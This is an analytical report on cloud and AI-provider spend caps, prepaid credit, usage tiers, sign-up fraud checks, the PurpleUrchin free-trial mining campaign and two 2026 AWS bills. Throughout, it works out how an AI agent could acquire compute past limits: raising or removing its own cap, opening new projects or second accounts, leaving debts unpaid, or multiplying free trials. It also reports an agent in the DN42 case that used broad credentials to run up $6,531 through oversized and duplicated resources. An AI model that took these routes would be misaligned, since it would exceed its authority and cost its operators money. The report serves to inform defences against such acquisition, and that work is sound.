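A provider can avoid overshoot if it knows the price of a purchase before accepting it. Amazon Braket, the AWS service that rents out quantum computers, lets a customer set a spending limit for a particular quantum device. Braket checks the cost of each task before accepting it and rejects any task that would cost more than what remains of the limit.

This works because a Braket task has a predictable price, made up of a fixed fee plus a fee for each "shot", or run of the program. If the task fee is $0.30 and each shot costs $0.01, a task with 1,000 shots costs $10.30. Braket can compare that figure with the remaining budget without waiting for billing data. Brokers use a similar check, called a pre-trade limit, on orders from trading algorithms.

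AWS also refuses to sell a customer an internet domain name if the price would take the project over its spend limit. A domain has a fixed price, whereas the cost of a virtual machine depends on how long it runs, which AWS and the customer may not know when the machine starts.

A provider could avoid depending on late billing data by setting aside the cost of each hour before it begins, and stopping the machine when the remaining budget is too small to cover the next one. At $55.04 an hour, a $1,000 budget would pay for 18 full hours and leave $9.28. The provider would need to keep a running total for the whole account, updated as each machine starts, and machines would still stop abruptly.

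At its re:Invent conference in December 2026, AWS chief executive Matt Garman announced Bedrock Gateway, which lets companies give each user, group or application a dollar budget for AI models. Garman said the gateway enforces the budget before a request reaches the model, according to Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent*. CIOL's *AWS Targets Faster Application Launches and Lower AI Costs for Scaling Businesses* (2026) reported that the product was still in a restricted preview.

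Requests to a model are harder to price in advance than quantum tasks, because the length of the answer isn't known. The gateway could price each request at the longest permitted answer, which would reject some affordable requests, or allow a small overshoot on the last one. Either error would be much smaller than a day of unmonitored spending. A budget for each application would also let a company limit one agent without affecting its staff, which a cap on a whole project can't do.

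### Whether caps should be the default

Most spend caps apply only if the account owner sets them, and owners who don't expect a large bill are unlikely to do so. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, argued in October 2026 that nearly all services that charge by usage should have hard caps by default, mainly because coding agents have made it very easy to start programs that cost money. He described someone who wakes up to a warning email sent at midnight and finds that a program spent several thousand dollars more while they slept. He would let customers remove the cap, but only by ticking a prominent box that makes them responsible for later charges.

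The main objection is that a cap can shut down a service that people are using. Willison replies that most businesses and individuals would prefer errors to an unexpected bill of more than $10,000. That seems right for a hobbyist or a small company with an experimental app. It is less convincing for an online shop that takes $10,000 an hour, where a cap triggered on the busiest day of the year could cost more than it saved. Help Net Security notes that under AWS's limits, the traffic that makes an app worth keeping online also uses up its budget. An attacker could take a site offline by sending it requests until it reached its cap.

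AWS seems to accept part of this objection. It says its spend limits are for experiments, learning and test projects, and suit live services only where a brief pause is acceptable. Google Cloud's caps reduce the harm by stopping a single service, so a company's database can keep running when a runaway AI feature is cut off. Nambi presents this as one of the caps' main advantages.

Stopping resources at a spend cap does more harm to some kinds of account than to others, so the default cap could vary by account type. A cap of a few hundred dollars on each new account would affect few established businesses and would protect the customers least able to pay a large bill. An owner whose app became popular could raise the cap. Willison's proposal is broader, but the argument for it is strongest for new and experimental accounts.

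Some companies have chosen a weaker default. In 2026, Cloudflare began creating a $10 budget alert for pay-as-you-go accounts that had none (*Budget alerts now on by default for Pay-as-you-go accounts*, 2026). Cloudflare processes usage once a day, so the email goes out the day after spending reaches the threshold. An agent could therefore spend $5,000 overnight before its operator received the $10 alert.

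A default cap would do most to limit what agents can acquire when nobody has chosen a limit. It would restrain an agent whose operator forgot to set one, or a thief using a key from a neglected account. An operator who wants the agent to have more compute could tick Willison's box.

### Who can raise the cap

At AWS, only an agent with owner's rights could change a project's spend limit. According to AWS, a higher limit would take effect immediately. If the agent removed the limit, AWS would also stop checking the project's costs against it. AWS's instructions are for making these changes on its website, but an agent that can operate a browser could follow them.

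Lifting a Google Cloud spend cap that has taken effect can have a larger effect than raising it, because the service then runs without any spend cap for the rest of the month unless the person who lifted it sets a higher amount. A person or agent with enough control over billing could also move the project to another billing account, which deletes its caps and restores any blocked service. In his test, 武井 received an email when he lifted the cap, so an operator might find out afterwards.

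An operator can prevent this by giving the agent a narrower role. According to Firebase, a Google Cloud user with the Project Owner role can manage caps, but one with the Project Editor role also needs a particular billing role. An agent with only the Editor role can still create and change most resources in the project, including GPU machines if the project has quota for them, and no spend cap would stop those machines.

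AWS's new sign-up process makes the division of rights less obvious. An AWS employee who tried it pasted a block of setup text into his coding agent, and the agent soon had him logged in with AWS's command-line tools installed. He never wrote a permission rule, because AWS and the agent set up access between the services automatically. An agent set up this way may be working under the owner's own login. Help Net Security advises reviewers of such accounts to check the permissions rather than assume a person chose them.

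An agent that can't change the cap may still be able to avoid it by creating a new project without one. To keep the agent within its budget, the operator must also deny it permission to create projects or to attach them to a means of payment.

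## Prepaid credits and usage tiers at model companies and GPU rental firms

A spend cap works only if the provider notices overspending in time. Prepaid credit seems safer because customers should lose only what they have already paid. OpenAI and Anthropic sell most of their API access through prepaid credit. An agent can use GPUs through these APIs without a GPU quota, as it can with Amazon Bedrock. How much it can use depends on whether the balance refills and how quickly access stops when the money runs out.

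### Automatic top-up

At both companies, only someone with billing rights can buy credit. An agent that holds just an API key can send requests to the models but can't buy credit itself. With automatic top-up on, however, the agent can trigger purchases by using the model, because the company charges the owner's card to restore the balance to a target whenever usage takes it below a set minimum.

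Suppose the minimum is $10 and the target is $60. An agent that uses $50 of credit a day costs the owner about $1,500 in a 30-day month, but the balance never exceeds $60, so an owner who looked only at the balance wouldn't notice anything unusual.

Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* describes automatic top-up as something the owner switches on, unlike OpenAI's, which is on by default. OpenAI's optional monthly limit on automatic purchases doesn't count manual ones, so if the limit is $200, anyone with billing rights can still buy another $300 by hand. OpenAI offers a similar automatic top-up for ChatGPT workspaces and warns that leaving the monthly limit blank "allows unlimited automatic reload purchases". For API customers, it restricts the size of each automatic purchase but not the number of purchases.

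Prepaid credit is less useful to an agent than cash. At both companies it expires after a year (sooner for some OpenAI customers in Japan) and is generally non-refundable. An agent whose operator has bought $1,000 of OpenAI credit can't easily use it to rent GPUs elsewhere.

### How usage tiers raise the limit

OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists three paid usage tiers. A customer who has bought $5 of credit in total enters the Build tier and can use up to $500 a month. The customer moves to Launch, with a limit of $5,000 a month, once total purchases reach $100, and to Grow, with a limit of $200,000 a month, once they reach $500. OpenAI lists no waiting time for moving up a tier.

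This system dates from 6 October 2026, when OpenAI reduced the number of tiers from five to three. The older system, as a user quoted it in the OpenAI forum thread *How to move up in Usage Tiers*, did require customers to wait after their first payment. The wait was seven days for the second and third tiers, 14 for the fourth and 30 for the top tier.

The table shows how an account would move up the usage tiers in each system if its first payment was made on 2 November, automatic top-up bought $50 of credit a day, and the agent used all of it.

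| Date | Current tiers: total bought | Current monthly limit | Older tiers: total bought | Older monthly limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 November | $50 | $500 | $50 | $100 |
| 3 November | $100 | $5,000 | $100 | $100 |
| 9 November | $400 | $5,000 | $150 | $1,000 |
| 11 November | $500 | $200,000 | $250 | $1,000 |
| 16 November | $750 | $200,000 | $500 | $5,000 |
| 2 December | $1,550 | $200,000 | $1,300 | $10,000 |

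Under the older tiers, the agent would have used up its $100 limit by the end of 3 November and then waited until 9 November. The current tiers never interrupt it. It reaches the top tier on the tenth day, and nobody has to do anything after the first purchase. It could get there on the first day by buying $500 at once, if OpenAI let such a new account hold that much credit. (OpenAI raised the older top limit at some point, because customers were describing it as $200,000 by October 2025.)

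The $500 and $5,000 limits barely restrain an account that uses only purchased credit, because a customer who uses $500 of it must have bought about $500, which already qualifies them for Grow. These limits matter mainly to customers who also have free credits.

Rate limits cap how fast an agent can spend. In the Build tier, an account can send one million tokens a minute to OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), input to that model costs $2 per million tokens, so an agent could spend $2 a minute on input alone. The Grow tier allows 40 million tokens a minute, or $80 a minute. At that rate, an agent would reach the $200,000 monthly limit in about 42 hours, provided the card charges kept going through.

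OpenAI also restricts sudden jumps in traffic. It advises customers who send at least a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes, and faster growth can cause errors. Going from one million to 40 million at that pace takes about two and a half hours, so the restriction would delay the agent only briefly.

Anthropic's tiers have similar limits but different rules for promotion. *Rate limits* lists monthly caps of $500 for the Start tier, $1,000 for Build and $200,000 for Scale. New customers may begin in an Evaluation tier with lower limits, partly to prevent fraud. Anthropic assigns tiers based on usage history and account standing but doesn't publish thresholds or waiting times. When a customer reaches the cap, access pauses until the first of the next month unless Anthropic grants a higher limit.

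Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?* states that no deposit or purchase moves a customer to a higher tier, with one exception. Linking the account to a Team subscription for its monthly credits raises the account to at least the Build tier. Customers can request higher limits once they are using at least half of their current ones.

Anthropic's usage tiers used to work more like OpenAI's. In 2025, customers could reach a $5,000 monthly limit by buying $400 of credit. Since then, OpenAI has dropped its waiting times for moving up a tier, and Anthropic has dropped its list of what each tier costs. An agent can work out that OpenAI's top tier costs $500, which also buys it $500 of model use. At Anthropic, it would have to build up a record of use without knowing how much was enough.

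### Whether OpenAI removed its hard limits in 2026

An owner who wants both automatic top-up and a maximum monthly bill needs a hard spend limit. OpenAI removed its hard API limits earlier in 2026 and brought them back on 22 July, according to *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents* (Baker, 2026), a post on the software vendor Torii's blog.

OpenAI's changelog confirms the July date but not the removal. The 22 July entry lists hard spend limits for organisations and projects as "added" and doesn't mention an earlier version. No entry from January 2026 onwards records a removal.

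OpenAI previously had such limits. In 2024, Willison's *OpenAI* quoted the text beside the new monthly cap for projects: once usage passed the cap, "subsequent API requests will be rejected".

Customers' complaints suggest that OpenAI removed the limits in 2025. In the forum thread *Monthly Budget Limit Silently removed*, a user noticed that their organisation-wide limit had become an alert. In *Project limits not being respected*, another user set a $1 budget on a test project and spent past it. That user says OpenAI's support staff confirmed that project limits only sent notifications. By October 2025, ea016 had reported on the discussion site Hacker News, in *OpenAI removed budget limits from their API, you can only get warnings*, that the hard limits had disappeared a few months earlier.

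Baker therefore seems right that the limits returned, but probably has the date of their removal wrong. Some project limits may have lasted longer, since users in a spring 2026 thread, *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, were still discussing a recent change.

Some of OpenAI's public information was also out of date for a while. A user complained in *Pricing page* that the company still promised to stop serving requests once a customer reached their monthly budget, when it only sent an email. An operator who believed the promise might have relied on a $100 budget to limit an unattended agent's spending.

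According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, the current limit works only if the owner turns on a setting called "Enforce a hard limit". It applies to total monthly spending, so it also covers usage paid for with manual purchases. OpenAI warns that spending can slightly exceed the limit. Anyone with permission to manage the organisation's or project's settings can raise the limit, and requests then resume.

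### What happens when the balance reaches zero

Because of the billing delay, a prepaid account can fall below zero before access stops. OpenAI tells customers not to treat the balance as an instantaneous cut-off, but doesn't publish how far below zero an account can go. In April 2026 a software engineer complained in a post on its forum, *[CRITICAL BILLING BUG] $563.88 debt accrued on a $5 Prepaid Account*, that an automated agent called OpenClaw had run up the debt. According to the engineer's records, OpenAI billed over 23 million tokens after the account was empty, even while the API was returning errors for lack of credit. The engineer quoted a support representative as replying that prepaid credits "do not always function as an immediate hard stop in real time".

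This is one customer's account, and the charge may have been a mistake. It works out at up to $24.50 per million tokens, more than twice GPT-6 Sol's output price, so the agent would have needed an expensive model. Billing errors seem to happen. In *Issue with negative API balance* (2025), several users reported unexplained negative balances of between about $160 and $205 around the same day in July. But the support reply is consistent with OpenAI's warning, and an agent that sends many requests at once is among the customers most likely to overspend their prepaid credits.

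A business that depends on its account will cover the shortfall with its next purchase. An agent that can open another account may never make that purchase, in which case the compute it used beyond its credits would be free unless OpenAI found another way to collect.

An empty balance normally stops usage, though. In February 2025, OpenAI accidentally switched some postpaid customers to prepaid billing, which caused their requests to fail for about two hours with errors about exceeding their quota (OpenAI, 2025).

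Anthropic's customers also lose access when they run out of credit, until they buy more. Its billing guide doesn't mention negative balances. Some organisations have arranged with Anthropic's sales team to pay by monthly invoice instead, so they have no balance to run out.

### Prepaid GPU rental

Prepayment is also common among smaller GPU rental companies. As of 2025, RunPod and Vast.ai, which both serve many individual developers, sold prepaid credit and stopped a customer's machines when the credit ran out. RunPod also had a default spending limit of $80 an hour, which customers could ask it to raise.

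An hourly limit of $80 works like a quota, allowing 29 H100s at once at the October 2026 index price of $2.74 per GPU-hour. Spending $80 every hour comes to $57,600 a month if the balance keeps refilling. With a $500 balance and no top-up, the agent gets about 182 GPU-hours, enough to run one H100 for a week or 29 of them for just over six hours.

The hourly limit strongly affects how fast an agent can grow. In OpenAI's top tier, which costs $500 to reach, an agent can spend $4,800 an hour on GPT-6 Sol input. That is 60 times RunPod's default hourly limit, and OpenAI raises its limits automatically.

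A GPU rental firm can enforce a prepaid balance more precisely than a model company, because it knows each machine's hourly price in advance. But storage charges continue after the machines stop, so the firm must eventually delete the data, absorb the cost or let the balance go negative.

### Two bills that no cap stopped

Free credits can look like a prepaid balance even when they don't limit spending. In *How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend*, Wang describes training a model on the couple's chat history with Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Wang, a student living on €425 a month, had $300 of free credits and expected the job to cost $150 to $200. It ran for about four hours overnight and cost £11,550, or about $15,500.

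That is an average of almost $3,900 an hour. If the charges built up evenly, the job used up the free credits in under five minutes, and Google Cloud then kept running it and billed Wang. Wang had set a £5 budget alert, but the email arrived hours after Wang discovered the charge. Google later waived three quarters of the bill, leaving £2,887.72.

A Microsoft Azure free account would have stopped when its credit ran out, but on Google Cloud, Wang's $300 credit only covered the first part of a postpaid bill. Even Google Cloud's 2026 spend caps might not have helped, because they let work in progress finish.

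In a much larger case, Axios reported in May 2026 that an unnamed company had spent about $500 million on Claude in a single month. According to Futurism, Axios's source was an AI consultant, who blamed the company for "failing to put usage limits on Claude licenses for employees". Android Authority's *A company spent $500 million in one month* and The Decoder's *One company reportedly spent $500 million on Claude in one month* repeat Axios's figure, so the claim rests on one consultant's account of an unnamed client.

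The figure is hard to believe for all but the largest companies. A business with 100,000 employees would have had to spend $5,000 on each of them that month. The figure could be exaggerated or cover a longer period.

Under Anthropic's terms, an agent working for a large customer might face fewer automatic limits than one working for a hobbyist. Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's product for large companies, charges a fee per user plus usage at API prices. Administrators can set spend limits for each user and for the organisation (ProPakistani, 2026). If a company sets none and pays by invoice, it has no prepaid balance to cap its spending either. Anthropic's largest API customers are in a Custom tier, which has no standard monthly cap, and arrange their limits with Anthropic directly.

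### When a prepaid balance is a true ceiling

Suppose an account starts the month with a balance of *B* dollars. If *A* is the total of automatic purchases that month and *M* the total of manual ones, the most it can spend is:

*B* + *A* + *M* + *r* × *d*

As before, *r* is the rate of spending and *d* is the billing delay. The balance *B* is the actual limit only when the other terms are zero.

An operator can bring *A* to zero by turning off automatic top-up. To control *M*, they can give the agent an API key without billing rights, although the agent may still persuade someone to buy more credit. Anthropic likewise says that people who pay for extra use of their Claude subscriptions can continue until they reach their monthly spend limit, or until their balance runs out "with auto-reload off".

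The last term depends on the provider, and higher tiers make it larger. With a $50 balance and a ten-minute delay, an agent spending the $2 a minute that OpenAI's Build tier allows for GPT-6 Sol input overshoots by $20. At the $80 a minute that Grow allows, it overshoots by $800, or 16 times the balance. An operator who relies on a small prepaid balance to cap spending should therefore also set lower rate limits for the agent's project, where the provider allows it.

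Even a perfectly enforced balance limits spending on only one account at one company. Baker makes this point about all the spend controls that AI companies introduced in the summer of 2026. Google can cap what a team spends on Gemini but can't see what it spends on Claude. Ten accounts with $50 each give an agent $500 of compute, and more if each can go below zero. A prepaid balance therefore caps the compute an agent can acquire only if nobody tops it up, the provider stops usage at zero and the agent can't get a second account.

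## Checks on new accounts and the free-trial mining campaigns

Whether an agent can get a second account depends on what the provider checks at signup. A new customer may turn out to be unable to pay, which is a credit risk, or may never intend to pay, which is fraud. Cloud providers check new customers mainly for fraud, whereas a bank deciding on a loan looks mainly at credit risk, using the borrower's income, debts and repayment record. Banks must also verify identities by law, and similar rules may apply to some cloud providers, but this section covers the checks providers run to protect their own revenue.

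### Card checks and the issuer's limit

Besides the $1 test charge, AWS requires the card's address to match the one the bank has on file. According to AWS's *Managing your payment verifications*, the bank may also ask for a one-time code, a confirmation in its app or a biometric check, and it sends codes only to the card's registered owner. This ties the account to a particular person more firmly than the test charge does. Banks also occasionally reject AWS's authorisation requests.

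None of these steps shows whether the customer can pay next month's bill. A $1 authorisation shows only that the card issuer would approve $1. For a credit card, the issuer ran a credit check when it opened the account and set a spending limit based on the result. The cloud provider relies on that check without seeing the limit. For a debit or prepaid card, the issuer may not have run a credit check, because the holder spends their own money.

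The card issuer's limit caps what the provider can collect, but on a postpaid account the customer may be able to use much more than that. Suppose a card has $3,000 of credit left and the customer runs machines that cost $50 an hour. The charges reach $3,000 after 60 hours, but if the provider charges the card once a month, the machines can run for the whole month, and the issuer then declines a bill of $36,000.

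Providers can reduce this risk by charging the card more often. Google Cloud's *Find out your Cloud Billing account type and charging cycle* describes threshold billing, which charges the customer whenever costs reach a certain amount. With a threshold of $500, the issuer in this example would approve six charges and decline the seventh, after 70 hours. The provider would lose that $500 plus whatever the customer used between the declined charge and the time the provider stopped the machines. With prepaid credit, the issuer has to approve the payment before the customer uses anything, so the issuer's limit does cap what one card can buy.

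### Payment history and fraud scores

The closest equivalent to a bank's credit check comes later, when a customer asks to pay by monthly invoice. Google Cloud's *Apply for an Invoiced Billing Account* requires a business that has been registered for at least a year and has spent $3,500 a month for the last three months, or $40,000 over the past 12. Google Cloud says customers who switch to invoices can also raise their quotas. An agent can't speed this up much by working faster, because it would need a year-old business and at least $10,500 of spending. By comparison, OpenAI's top usage tier costs $500 and has no waiting time.

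Fraud scoring estimates how closely a new customer resembles past abusers. GitLab stores customers' software code and runs automatic tests on it using GitLab's machines. GitLab's *Arkose Protect* describes how an outside company, Arkose Labs, rates each sign-up using the device's technical details and behavior. Normally, fewer than 10% of users get a high-risk rating.

The rating determines which further checks apply. Under GitLab's *Identity verification*, everyone confirms an email address, medium-risk users also verify a phone number, and high-risk users may need to provide a credit card. GitLab doesn't charge the card or connect it to billing, so the card serves only as a fraud check. GitLab also refuses any phone number or card associated with a user it has banned.

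Stripe's fraud tool, Radar, can make similar comparisons across the many businesses that use Stripe for payments. *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse*, by Lin and Wang, explains that Radar uses the history of a card and device across these businesses to check whether the card has led to paid subscriptions after earlier free trials, or to failed charges. A card that someone has abused at one company can therefore count against them at every company that uses Radar.

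While postpaid customers' usage is still building up, Radar also tries to predict which of them won't pay. Bakouch writes in *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* that the seller can then demand a top-up or cut off service. This prediction overlaps with a credit check because it concerns an unpaid debt, though Stripe presents it as a way to catch people who never meant to pay.

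Providers also limit the damage a bad customer can do after passing the account checks. Google Cloud allows each customer one free trial, with $300 of credit for 90 days and no GPUs or quota increases. The trial terms limit customers to eight processor cores at once and forbid cryptocurrency mining, which means running calculations that a currency's network rewards with new coins. Mining is a common use for stolen compute because any computer can earn money this way.

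### The PurpleUrchin campaign

In October 2022 the cloud security company Sysdig reported that criminals were opening free accounts in bulk to mine cryptocurrency, a campaign it named PurpleUrchin. Morin (2022), in *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions*, counted more than 30 accounts at GitHub, 2,000 at Heroku and 900 at Buddy. GitHub and Buddy run automatic tests on customers' code, and Heroku hosts apps. The operators had automated the whole sign-up process, including solving the puzzles meant to tell people from software.

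Sysdig found the campaign through the software the accounts ran. One of its tools flagged suspicious behaviour in a package on a public site, and the package's odd name prompted researchers to look further. They found more than 130 related packages, which led them to the accounts.

Each account provided little compute. GitHub gave free users 2,000 minutes a month, or about 33 hours, on a machine with two processor cores and 8 GB of memory. Morin estimated that each account cost GitHub $15 a month, and that accounts at the other providers cost $7 to $10. Morin based these estimates on the prices for paying customers, so the providers' actual costs were probably lower.

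Mining with these machines was extremely inefficient. Morin estimated that the criminals would need several thousand free accounts to earn $137, using about $103,000 of GitHub's resources, or about $750 of compute for each dollar of income. The $137 seems to be roughly the price of one coin of Monero, a well-known cryptocurrency. It is not a record of what the criminals earned, and PurpleUrchin was mining more obscure coins.

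If all the accounts Sysdig counted had been active in the same month, they would have cost the three providers about $21,000 to $29,000. At Morin's ratio, the criminals would have earned less than $40. Morin was puzzled by such low earnings and suggested that the campaign might be a trial run for more valuable coins, preparation for an attack on a cryptocurrency, or a decoy.

Three months later, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*. It reported more than 130,000 accounts, 100,723 of them at Heroku, and traced the miners' activity back to August 2019. Unit 42 had collected more than 250 GB of the miners' data, which probably explains why its count was over 40 times Sysdig's. Outside researchers can evidently miss most of the accounts in a campaign they have already discovered.

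Some of the accounts also had unpaid bills. Unit 42 concluded that the group had used fake or possibly stolen card details, run up charges and abandoned the accounts. One of the largest debts it found was $190, though it suspected that others were larger.

### Many accounts, little compute

The sign-up checks did little to limit the number of accounts. The group was opening three to five GitHub accounts a minute at its peak in November 2022, after Sysdig had published its report. Morin's $103,000 estimate implies about 7,000 accounts at $15 each. The group could have opened that many in 23 to 39 hours at its peak rate.

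The limits on each account were more effective. If all 130,000 accounts had used one month's allowance, at $7 to $15 each, the total would have been $0.9 million to $2 million over more than three years. A single AWS account running 11 of the large H100 machines described earlier would spend that much in two to five months. The actual total is uncertain because providers may have closed many accounts early, while others may have lasted several months.

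An account that runs up $190 on postpaid credit and never pays yields at least 12 times as much as one that uses GitHub's free allowance. A provider worried about mass sign-ups may therefore benefit more from delaying credit to new customers than from making the sign-up form harder to complete.

PurpleUrchin's tiny income is also a poor measure of what the compute was worth. Seven thousand GitHub accounts provide about 230,000 machine-hours. A miner could earn $137 from that, but an agent could use the machines directly for tasks such as testing software or processing data. They would be poorly suited to running a large language model, which needs GPUs and far more than 8 GB of memory. Unlike mining, much AI work doesn't divide easily among thousands of small, short-lived machines.

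### What providers changed

Providers started responding to free-trial mining before anyone reported PurpleUrchin. In May 2021 GitLab began requiring new free users to provide a valid card before they could use its shared machines, according to The Daily Swig's *Security control could be rolled out more widely*. GitLab said miners were raising its costs and slowing the service for other customers. GitLab's *Instance Resiliency* describes a later plan to monitor continuously for abuse and so catch accounts that had passed the sign-up checks.

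Stricter checks at one company may send abusers elsewhere. Unit 42 thought PurpleUrchin had probably chosen GitHub because accounts there were easier to create. GitLab introduced risk-based checks in 2022, turned off by default, and made them generally available in 2024.

AWS made a larger change in July 2025. Before then, new customers received free allowances for 12 months, and AWS charged them for any usage beyond those. On the current Free plan, AWS doesn't charge customers unless they upgrade, and it blocks services that would use up all their credit at once. AWS doesn't say that mining prompted the change, but a fraudulent account on the Free plan can no longer run up a debt. Customers can still choose a paid plan at sign-up, which gives them postpaid credit immediately.

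### Sign-up fraud in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft's *Cyber Signals Issue 9* (2025) reported that the company had blocked about 1.6 million sign-up attempts by bots every hour between April 2024 and April 2025, or about 14 billion over the year. The figure covers all of Microsoft's services, including email, and one bot can make many attempts, so it doesn't show how many bots were trying to get cloud machines. Microsoft didn't publish the number of attempts that succeeded.

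Stripe has published more specific figures, though it sells fraud detection and so has an interest in drawing attention to the problem. Lin and Wang reported that the number of abusive free trials Stripe detected rose 6.2-fold between November 2025 and February 2026, with AI companies accounting for much of the increase. In two months, Stripe blocked more than 550,000 high-risk trials at four AI companies, which it estimated would have cost them $4.4 million in compute. That is $8 a trial, close to what each PurpleUrchin account cost, but the compute now includes access to large language models, and $8 would pay for four million input tokens on GPT-6 Sol.

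Every's *How Stripe is building for an agent native world*, an interview transcript, mentions a large AI company whose free trials each cost it $25 in model use. Only 4% of the trials led to a paid subscription, so the company spent $625 on trials for each paying customer. According to Stripe, most of the people who didn't subscribe were abusers.

Stripe has given different estimates of how common this is. In the interview, the company estimated that about 7% of sign-ups at AI companies come from people who open multiple accounts to abuse a service. Bakouch linked more than one in six sign-ups to the same kind of abuse. The definitions may differ, or the problem may have grown between the two statements.

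Blocking more sign-ups also turns away some honest customers. Stripe advertises 95% precision in blocking fraudulent trials, which means about one in 20 of the trials it blocks is legitimate. If that held for the 550,000 trials, Stripe turned away about 27,500 genuine users. AI companies rely on trials to find customers, so they are unlikely to make the checks strict enough to stop all abuse. According to a report carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, some have instead shortened their trials, tightened rate limits or started asking for payment details earlier.

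### What carries over to an AI agent

An AI agent makes it cheaper to open accounts, but ordinary scripts had already made it very cheap by 2022. The agent's main advantage over scripts is that it can adapt when a sign-up page changes and write a convincing description of a business that doesn't exist. Bakouch says fraudsters already use generative AI to create identities, documents and websites that pass many platforms' verification.

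But cheaper labour doesn't give the agent more payment cards or phone numbers. If it has *m* cards and the provider's fraud system tolerates *k* accounts per card, it can open at most *m* × *k* accounts that require a card. With 20 cards, two accounts per card and $8 of compute per trial, the trials provide $320 of compute. The same 20 cards, with $3,000 of available credit each, could pay for $60,000 of compute. An agent with genuine access to cards would therefore get far more compute by buying it than by collecting free trials.

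Checks that providers calibrated to deter miners may be too weak to deter an AI agent. Morin estimates that a miner earns about two cents from each GitHub account, so any check that costs more than that to pass makes mining unprofitable. An agent that can use the compute directly might value the same account at up to $15.

Monitoring for mining would also be less useful against an agent that uses its accounts to run models or test code. Mining software is recognisable, and few legitimate customers need to run it on a free account, but the agent's work would look much more like an ordinary customer's. The provider could still notice that many accounts shared a card or device, or did the same work at the same time.

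Most of these checks depend on the card, the device and the account's behaviour, so they apply to an agent much as they do to a person. Providers also have less reason to refuse software outright now that customers use agents to sign up and buy things. In January 2026, Google Cloud's *Free cloud features and trial offer* still said the company used payment details "to distinguish actual people from robots". By August, the equivalent line said they helped "to reduce fraud". Stripe now scores payments on how likely they are to come from a malicious bot, and tries not to block agents that a customer has authorised.

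An agent that pays its bills could pass these checks without deceiving anyone. If its operator provides a valid card and the charges go through, little would trigger the fraud system, whether the agent spends $50 or $50,000. A long record of successful payments would also help the operator qualify to pay by invoice. An agent using a stolen key avoids the sign-up checks because the victim has already passed them.

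## Two AWS bills of 2026: an agent with its owner's credentials and a thief with stolen keys

In May 2026 an AI agent ran up an AWS bill of $6,531.30 in about a day, using credentials its owner had given it. In a separate case, thieves used stolen keys to run up $14,000 in charges in a day on a three-person agency's account. Both account holders had already passed AWS's sign-up checks, so only the limits on existing customers could have stopped the spending.

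### An agent's scan of a hobbyist network

DN42 is a network where hobbyists practise the techniques used to run the internet's main routes, mostly on small, cheap machines. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) includes the agent's messages and chat logs from the network's members. This account and the operator's own statements are the only records of the case, and the size of the bill is known only from the operator.

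On 9 May an account called JertLinc3522 posted a request on the site where DN42 keeps its registration files. The poster claimed to be an AI agent whose user had asked it to join the network and index it. It asked an administrator to register it because, it said, its instructions barred it from writing code there. It also said it had only until the following week, when its AWS key would expire. Members told it to read the registration guide and closed the request. One member thought the message didn't sound much like an agent's and suspected a scam. A person may therefore have written some of what members took for the agent's words.

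The agent later submitted a proper registration request and prepared its scan. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, the operator had given it full access to AWS. The agent decided it needed five m8g.12xlarge machines, each with 48 vCPUs and no GPUs. It added load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, and Lambda functions, which run small programs without a dedicated machine. It planned to scan at 20 gigabits per second, with spare capacity in case something failed. Community members estimated that a $5-a-month machine could have done the job, and the bill would have covered that machine for more than a century.

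The agent had described its setup in a CloudFormation template, a file that AWS uses to build a set of resources at once. It then applied the template repeatedly and created duplicate resources.

DN42's members, meanwhile, had quietly agreed to waste the agent's tokens and its owner's money. They asked it to calculate how long it would take to scan a block of about 10³⁶ addresses. At a billion addresses a second, the scan would take about 40 billion billion years. They also tried to make the agent send needless outgoing traffic, which AWS charges for. The effect on the bill is unclear, but these attempts show that people with no access to an account can try to raise its costs just by talking to the agent.

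The agent ran for about 24 hours before the operator shut it down. InfoQ reports that the operator noticed the problem when AWS charged the card, and that AWS later agreed to accept $1,894. The operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". DN42 banned the agent and ruled that only real people could take part.

### What the $6,531 paid for

The bill averages about $272 an hour over 24 hours. The list price of an m8g.12xlarge in Northern Virginia is about $2.15 an hour, so the five machines in the original plan would have cost $10.77 an hour, or about $258 for the day, which is 4% of the bill. Duplicate machines and other services must account for most of the remaining $6,273.

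To reach the total with duplicate machines alone, the agent would have needed an average of 126 machines running all day, or about 25 copies of the original five. Together they would have used more than 6,000 vCPUs, and a hobbyist's account is unlikely to have a quota that large in one region.

Traffic could have cost much more than the machines. AWS usually charges about $0.09 per gigabyte sent to the internet, so sending 20 gigabits per second costs about $810 an hour. About eight hours at that speed would account for the entire bill. The agent can't have sent traffic at its planned speed for the whole day, but shorter bursts combined with a few duplicate sets of machines would be consistent with the total.

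### Stolen keys and Amazon Bedrock

Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant, described the other case on LinkedIn, and InfoQ reported it. The agency normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers took access keys from one of its EC2 machines and used them to run Claude models through Bedrock. They spent $14,000 in a day, equal to more than 75 years of the agency's usual bills.

The agency had used the same keys for an experimental chatbot, designed for Haiku, one of Anthropic's cheaper models. It expected to pay less than $100. But the keys gave full access to Bedrock, and in 2025 AWS had removed the setting customers used to switch on individual models, so anyone with the keys could use the expensive models too.

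The agency probably had a GPU quota of zero, so the thieves might not have been able to rent any H100s. But the $14,000 they spent on Bedrock would have rented 85 of them for a day at AWS's price.

The case rests on one consultant's account of an unnamed customer, but security companies have documented much larger thefts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) calls the theft of access to large language models "LLMjacking". As quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, the report puts fraudulent charges at more than $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and at $1 million in total for some victims. In 2024, Sysdig estimated that such theft could cost over $46,000 a day, according to Krebs on Security (2024).

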